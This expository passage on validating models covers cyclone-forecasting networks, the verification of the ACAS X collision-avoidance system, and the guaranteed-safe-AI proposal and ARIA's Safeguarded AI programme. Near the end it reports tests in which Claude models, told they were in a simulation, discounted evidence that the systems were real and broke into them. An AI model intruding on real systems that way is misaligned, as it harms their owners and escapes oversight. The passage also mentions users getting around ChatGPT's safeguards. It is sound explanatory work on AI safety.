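A forecast can be accurate overall and still contain a wind that the pressure could not produce. In a tropical cyclone, air moves in a circle because the pull toward the low pressure at the center nearly balances the outward forces on the moving air. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, this gives

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r is the distance from the center, V is the wind speed around it, g is gravity and f measures the effect of the earth's rotation. If the wind is 50 m/s at a distance of 50 km and f is 0.00005 per second, the right side is 0.05 + 0.0025 = 0.0525 m/s². Dividing by g shows that Z must rise by about 5.4 meters per kilometer. If a forecast has the same wind but half that slope, its wind and pressure don't satisfy the equation.

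Strong cyclones in ERA5 satisfy this balance. FourCastNet's forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the center, and the networks trained on all the data were no more consistent with it than those trained without strong cyclones. The violation therefore doesn't explain why only the networks trained without strong cyclones failed on Category 5 storms, and enforcing the balance might not fix that failure.

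Other tests were more favorable. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) gave Pangu-Weather artificial starting conditions unlike its training data. When they disturbed the pressure pattern in air at rest, the winds adjusted to a realistic balance over about six hours. After correcting for an overall bias in cyclone strength, Chalumeau and colleagues found that DeepMind's models reproduced how wind and pressure vary together in cyclones.

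Learned models are worse than physical models at reproducing the butterfly effect, in which tiny changes to the starting conditions grow quickly, first at small scales and then at larger ones. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found no such growth in learned models of the usual kind. They also trained a network to predict past weather, and it was skillful to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days for a forecast. Predicting backward should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase details needed to reconstruct the past from the equations.

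They trace both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast processes. In a simplified mathematical atmosphere, networks trained on complete data showed something like the butterfly effect and could no longer run backward, but their forecast errors were about seven times larger. Pangu-Weather followed a similar pattern. Its 24-hour-step version was skillful for 9.3 days, while its one-hour-step version behaved more like a physical model but was skillful for only 2.0 days. Part of that loss may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each of which can add an error.

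If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, a learned model can forecast large-scale weather better partly because it leaves out some real behavior of the atmosphere. Good forecasts are then weak evidence that a network models the atmosphere faithfully, and a more faithful model might forecast less well.

### Equations for some parts and networks for others

A hybrid model keeps the physical equations that scientists trust most and learns the rest. The best-known example is NeuralGCM, introduced in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023). At each time step, a conventional solver uses the equations to calculate the large-scale flow. A neural network supplies the effects of clouds and other processes too small for the grid, replacing the hand-tuned formulas that conventional models use.

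*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared NeuralGCM with three purely learned ensembles, using forecasts from a single starting date. In the large-scale atmosphere, energy on balance moves from smaller swirls of air to larger ones. NeuralGCM reproduced this transfer. The learned ensembles had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not move it correctly between scales.

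The hybrid also had too little energy at scales of a few hundred kilometers and below, and small differences between its forecasts grew too slowly. Both faults appear near the smallest scales its grid can resolve, where the learned part takes over from the equations.

NeuralGCM's equations apply to weather of any strength, but this doesn't guarantee good forecasts of unprecedented storms. Hurricanes draw their energy from moisture condensing in clouds, which the model's neural network handles instead of the equations. The grid cells, about 150 km wide, are also too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. Sun and colleagues say hybrids should be tested before anyone assumes they solve the problem of missing cyclones.

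### What frequent scoring can establish

A center that issues four forecasts a day can score 1,460 a year, each at thousands of weather stations. These scores support unusually strong claims about average accuracy, because the models are tested under the same conditions in which they are used. If the climate or the instruments change, the new scores will reflect it. Forecasters can also check a model's probabilities. It should have rained on about 30 percent of the occasions when the model gave a 30 percent chance of rain. These checks don't require understanding the model's internals, so they work equally well for physical equations and learned networks.

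Scoring forecasts also reveals faults quickly. In the 2025 hurricane season, ECMWF's learned model predicted intensity less accurately than a simple forecast based on past averages. By August 2026, ECMWF had introduced a correction that cut the error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 storms, though so far only for the single forecast, not the ensemble.

Rare events give much less evidence. Suppose a model has a flaw that ruins its forecast for one strong cyclone in 50. A test on 20 independent strong cyclones would have a 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent, chance of missing the flaw. A large number of broken weather records is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one heat wave can break records in thousands of neighboring grid cells. The same shortage of cases makes it hard to validate any model that rarely fails.

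A physical model uses the same equations of motion for weak and strong storms, so its ordinary forecasts test part of what it needs to forecast extremes. Its hand-tuned formulas may still fail in extreme conditions, and the IFS ensemble's poor record on heat in 2022 shows that using physical equations does not guarantee reliable forecasts of extremes. Researchers can test a learned model without waiting for new extremes by removing past ones from its training data and checking how well it forecasts them. The one careful experiment of this kind on cyclones suggests that good scores on everyday weather are no reason to trust a learned model's forecast of a storm stronger than any in its training data.

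Forecasters can reduce the risk by using both kinds of model. Alet and colleagues found that adding DeepMind's model to a blend of existing models improved track forecasts by 28 percent on average and intensity forecasts by 6 percent. At longer ranges, the existing blend predicted intensity better than DeepMind's model did alone. Combining the models helps partly because the learned model tends to make different mistakes from the physical ones, so forecasters can use disagreement between them to spot a problem. Agreement doesn't rule out a problem, because the models often start from similar analyses, and an error in those analyses could affect all the forecasts.

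## Safety proofs and the need to validate the model they assume

Forecasters can score a weather model every day, but engineers can't wait for airliners to collide to find out how well a collision-avoidance system works. They have to judge the system largely against a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, which requires both verification and validation. Verification means showing that a system meets a specification, given a model of its surroundings. Validation means showing that the model matches the real surroundings closely enough for the purpose. For the navigation program, a proof about its routes is verification, and comparing its street graph with the actual streets is validation.

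Engineers did some of each for ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed it to replace TCAS, an older system that all large passenger and cargo aircraft must carry.

### Computing advice from a written model

TCAS follows human-written rules that extend both aircraft's paths in straight lines and assume that a pilot responds after five seconds with an acceleration of a quarter g (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*). In 2002, two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had issued an instruction to climb to one crew and an instruction to descend to the other. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and TCAS did not reverse its advice to the second crew.

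Engineers later added a rule for this situation. For ACAS X, however, they stopped writing rules about what to advise. They wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and had a computer work out the best advice. The model is a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- The states describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft.
- The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory.
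- The probabilities say how likely each next state is after each action. They allow for pilots who respond late.
- The costs are large for a near collision and small for an advisory, with extra costs for reversing or strengthening one.

Dynamic programming finds the best action in every state by working backward from the moment of a possible collision. Suppose a collision has a penalty of 1,000 points and an advisory has a penalty of 1. One step before the possible collision, the aircraft is level with another aircraft, the intruder. With no advisory, it has a 60 percent chance of staying level and colliding, so the expected penalty is 600. With a climb advisory, the chance falls to 10 percent, and the expected penalty is 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 101. The computer therefore records "climb" and 101 for this state. Suppose it also finds an expected penalty of 1 for being slightly above or below the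 intruder at this step.

It can now calculate the costs for an aircraft that is level with the intruder one step earlier:

- No advisory: 0.6 × 101 + 0.4 × 1 = 61
- Climb: 1 + 0.1 × 101 + 0.9 × 1 = 12

Climbing is better again, and the earlier advisory carries a much lower penalty than the later one. The computer works out each step using only the penalties from the step after it, so it doesn't have to list every possible path. The real calculation covered up to 10 million states and took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current state once a second and looks up the best action in the resulting table.

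Some of the advice surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to wait a moment and see which one ends up higher. The model and the costs are explicit, so an engineer can read and change them. But the table made from them is a very long list of scores, so checking whether the advice is safe requires some means other than reading it.

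### What the radar data could test

Near collisions are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency directly from recordings, so MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a statistical model of aircraft encounters. *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (2008) describes the model, which is based on nine months of data from more than 120 radar sensors across the United States. Engineers can use it to generate large numbers of random close encounters and simulate how a collision-avoidance system would handle them.

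Kochenderfer and colleagues also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. They added simulations of particular procedures and unlikely encounters that are hard to resolve. They report a risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 0.090 for TCAS and 0.048 for an early version of ACAS X, which also gave 40 percent fewer alerts.

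These tests are good evidence about average performance in American airspace at the time, but they don't show that the advice is safe in every encounter. A replay also can't show how pilots would have responded to advice they never received, so the simulation has to assume a response. Londner and Moss write in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that the usual assumptions treat all encounters alike, which can understate the risk in those where pilots are unlikely to respond. Such assumptions can also affect the advice itself. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer point out in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that an earlier design assumed pilots respond to every alert in the same way, and that safety can suffer when they don't.

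The tests also showed that the designers had not modeled approaches to parallel runways, in which aircraft fly close together on purpose. During these approaches, ACAS X issued 2,783 more advisories than TCAS, an increase of more than a third. The dynamic programming had worked correctly, but it had optimized the advice only for the situations in the model.

### Proving that advice is safe

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, took a different approach. They wanted to know in exactly which situations a piece of advice prevents a near collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They worked in three steps:

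1. They wrote a formula for the *safe region* of each advisory, the set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will avoid a near collision.
2. They described the motion of both aircraft with differential equations and used a theorem prover to show that the formula is correct.
3. They compared the safe regions with the advice in the ACAS X table at each of its 648,591,384,375 grid points.

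The proof covers infinitely many flight paths, including those where the pilot climbs faster than the advisory requires. It also makes strong assumptions: the intruder never turns or changes speed, the pilot's aircraft doesn't turn, the system knows both positions exactly, and the pilot complies within a set time and with at least a set acceleration.

When the pilot took three seconds to respond, the table's advisory fell outside the safe region at 15.2 billion points, or 2.3 percent, although a different advisory would have been safe. The remaining 97.7 percent includes points where no available advisory met the conditions for safety, so it is not a safety rate.

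In one of these cases, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 50 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 50 feet per second, and the two will meet horizontally in about 22 seconds. If both hold their vertical speeds, each will move about 1,100 feet vertically and they will pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table's advice was "do not climb." A pilot who obeys at once, slowing the climb at a quarter g, rises another 155 feet before leveling off. When the aircraft meet, the intruder is 89 feet above the pilot's starting altitude. They are then about 66 feet apart vertically, which counts as a near collision.

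Jeannin and colleagues traced this fault mainly to the table's inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve those estimates. Many of the other cases were less serious, because the analysis assumed that a pilot would follow the first advisory forever, while ACAS X can change its advice every second. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allowed for such changes. This left between 32 million and 899 million points, depending on the pilot's assumed delay and acceleration, at which later advice might not be able to correct the first advisory, even though a safe sequence of advisories existed.

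The proof applies to the safe regions, not to ACAS X as a whole. Between grid points, the system blends the scores of neighboring points, and the blend can favor an advisory that is not the best one at any of them. The comparison also left out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification. Testing also found faults, including a very similar "do not climb" case that the ACAS X team had discovered independently through simulation.

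*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes some of the earlier assumptions by treating the intruder as a second player who makes its own decisions, so its proofs also cover intruders that change course. Neither version of the proof can establish how often real pilots comply in time, which has to be measured from the radar recordings.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

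In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose applying this kind of argument to AI systems in general, using a safety guarantee with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, that anyone can check. In the ACAS X analysis, these were the equations of motion, the definition of a near collision and the theorem prover.

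People need to understand the world model and the specification, but they don't need to understand the AI system being tested, which can be any neural network. The ACAS X table, for example, contains no reasons for its advice, but Jeannin and colleagues could check that advice against a model they understood. The proposal therefore doesn't depend on interpretability researchers explaining how a network works.

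Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if someone succeeded in building them:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions are implicit in the training data and the design of the system |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people cannot read |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that people have proposed |
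| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 is realistic only for narrow properties. For example, a program that sorts a list alphabetically can be correct whatever is happening outside the computer. The probabilistic model behind ACAS X seems closest to level 3, since nobody can derive a pilot's reaction time from physics.

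People could write some of these models by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers. For more complex environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models write the world model as a program, which experts then audit. This would avoid much of the labor that slowed Cyc. But in the board-game experiments, a program written this way passed all its tests even though it lacked a tiebreak rule that nobody had described. An auditor may find a missing rule harder to notice than a wrong one.

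Specifications also get harder to write as the task becomes more open. A rule that aircraft must stay 500 feet apart is easy to state precisely, but a rule never to give harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a very detailed model of what people do with advice. The paper also ranks specifications, from none to a complete account of everything people might want. Most specifications engineers can write today cover limited properties, such as the distance between aircraft.

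Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is not enough for high-stakes systems. They note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also consider the objection that the world may be too complex for anyone to model accurately enough. One of their several answers is that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, accurate models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could read or audit them.

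### What ARIA has built and changed

The largest attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work with mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. A "gatekeeper" would let the AI's decisions through only if they came with a proof of safety. ARIA hoped the demonstration would help persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

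The programme changed its plans in late 2025. It had set aside £18 million for a team that would train AI systems to write models and proofs. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain many of these abilities anyway. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and spent the money on tools. It also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and moved its focus to cybersecurity.

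Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme with Dalrymple as an adviser, adds in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to produce an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs, and that people can use to review them. The agency has funded 22 theory projects on languages for world models, specifications and proofs. One of its earlier applied teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

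As of December 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency was still building and testing the toolkit. It had also committed £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code that runs on Android devices. ARIA sensibly requires each team to state its assumptions about attackers before a separate team tries to break the system. The second team can find attacks that the first team's assumptions left out.

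Software is better suited to safety proofs than an energy network, because the code being verified is the code that runs. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter. A proof about software still requires assumptions about the processor and the attacker, but engineers know far more about processors than about how people will behave in an emergency. ARIA's change of direction probably makes success more likely, but it postpones the hardest part of the original idea, which was to model the physical and social world well enough for a guarantee to be meaningful.

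### How an error in the model limits a proof

A skeptic can object that a safety proof only replaces the task of showing that the system is safe with that of showing that the model is right, which may be no easier. Ammann partly agrees, writing that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions.

The objection has a simple mathematical form. Let F be the event that the system fails within an hour. Let d be the distance between the model and reality, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Since F is one of those events,

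P(F in reality) ≤ P(F in the model) + d

Suppose engineers prove a failure rate of one in a billion per hour, and the distance between model and reality is one in ten thousand. The bound is then

0.000000001 + 0.0001 = 0.000100001

The bound is effectively one in ten thousand. Lowering the proven failure probability to one in a trillion would barely change it, while halving the model's error would halve it.

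By comparison, if a system with a true failure rate of p per hour is tested directly for n hours, the chance of seeing no failure is about e^(−pn). Ruling out a rate of p or higher with 95 percent confidence requires this chance to fall to 5 percent, which takes about 3/p hours without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | One system running nonstop | 10,000 systems running nonstop |
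|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 3 hours |
| One in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

A proof is attractive for very low failure rates because nobody can do 3 billion hours of testing before a system goes into service. But in the example, the proof and the validated model together support only a claim that 30,000 hours of testing alone could have supported.

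Small errors in a model also compound over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand, that lower bound is about 90 percent after 1,000 steps and 37 percent after 10,000.

All these figures are worst cases because the distance d counts every error in the model, including harmless ones, such as a wrong estimate of how often aircraft turn left instead of right. If none of the errors affects collisions, the true failure rate could still be close to one in a billion, but this is difficult to show. Engineers could measure the distance for collisions alone, but then they would need to observe collisions, which would again take 3 billion hours.

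### Why a written model may still be worth having

Defenders of proofs can answer that validating the model is often easier than testing the whole system for rare accidents, because a written model breaks one question about rare accidents into several about common events. For example, engineers can measure how quickly pilots respond to advisories without waiting for a near collision. If none of 30,000 recorded responses took longer than five seconds, engineers could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 responses are that slow, provided future pilots and situations are similar. In practice, radar recordings show that pilots sometimes ignore or contradict an advisory, so engineers know that the assumption of a prompt response sometimes fails and can estimate how often.

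Such estimates have to be combined carefully. If a slow response and a sudden turn by the intruder each occur in one encounter in ten thousand, and they are independent, they occur together in one encounter in a hundred million. But a confusing situation might cause both, so they could occur together far more often.

Safety proofs can be reused. The safe regions contain symbols for quantities such as the pilot's delay, so the same proof works for new values and for new versions of the ACAS X table, whereas thirty thousand hours of testing one version may provide little evidence about the next. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to transfer the proof from the form of the safe region that is easiest to prove to an equivalent form that is easier to compute, without proving everything again.

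Engineers can also make a model deliberately cautious. The proof can cover every pilot behavior within some range, such as any climb or descent with an acceleration of up to g/3 before the pilot complies, instead of relying on an exact prediction. The guarantee then holds for all pilots within the range, and the model doesn't need to include the probability of each behavior. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behavior in general. However, engineers can prove less as the range widens, and with a wide enough range, no advice would be provably safe. In the 2016 analysis, when the range grew from almost no acceleration to g/2 and the pilot took five seconds to respond, the number of points without any provably safe advisory rose from 11.0 billion to 13.5 billion.

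The system can also check its assumptions while it operates. ACAS X could detect that an intruder has begun to turn, so that the proof that assumes straight flight no longer applies. Jeannin and colleagues suggested a related safeguard, in which the aircraft's computer compares each advisory with the safe regions and replaces it with a provably safe one if one exists. ARIA's plan includes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model. Such a monitor is useful only if it gives a warning early enough and the system has a safe action to take.

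The system also has to act on evidence that its model is wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes tests in which Claude models were told that their surroundings were simulated, although a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that the outside systems were real, and broke into them.

An emergent model also needs validation. The cyclone networks had in effect learned a limit on storm strength, which researchers discovered only by retraining them. A written model would probably have contained that limit as a number that someone could question. Dalrymple and colleagues write more generally that every safety argument depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

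This argument is strong against anyone who would trust a network because it seems to have learned a good model. It is weaker against someone who prefers to test the whole system, since that requires only one large assumption, that conditions will stay the same. Testing may be the better method for weather forecasts, which meteorologists can score every day. Another limit is that people can only write down the assumptions they think of. The designers of ACAS X did not list "no parallel approaches" as an assumption, and before the Tempe crash, Uber's rules did not assign a goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

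### Mathematics, where the rules are the subject

Mathematical models need almost no validation. The definitions behind a theorem about prime numbers describe those numbers completely, so there is no separate world for the model to misrepresent. The rules of chess likewise define the game completely.

People can rely on some AI-written proofs even though they can't rely on the AI that wrote them. In the programming language Lean, for example, a small, trusted program checks every step of a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45 percent of them came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). OpenAI withdrew three preprints a day later because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722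 manuscripts* (October 2026).

Lean would reject a proof if a sign error made one of its steps invalid, but if the error were in a definition, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. After a successful check, the main open question is therefore whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means.

A formal statement can differ from its intended meaning in ways that are easy to miss. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so subtraction stops there, and 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who used these numbers to write "a − b is never negative" could prove it correctly, even though it is false for ordinary subtraction. To catch such a mistake, a mathematician has to read the theorem and the definitions it uses, but can leave the computer to check the proof, even if the proof is thousands of lines long.
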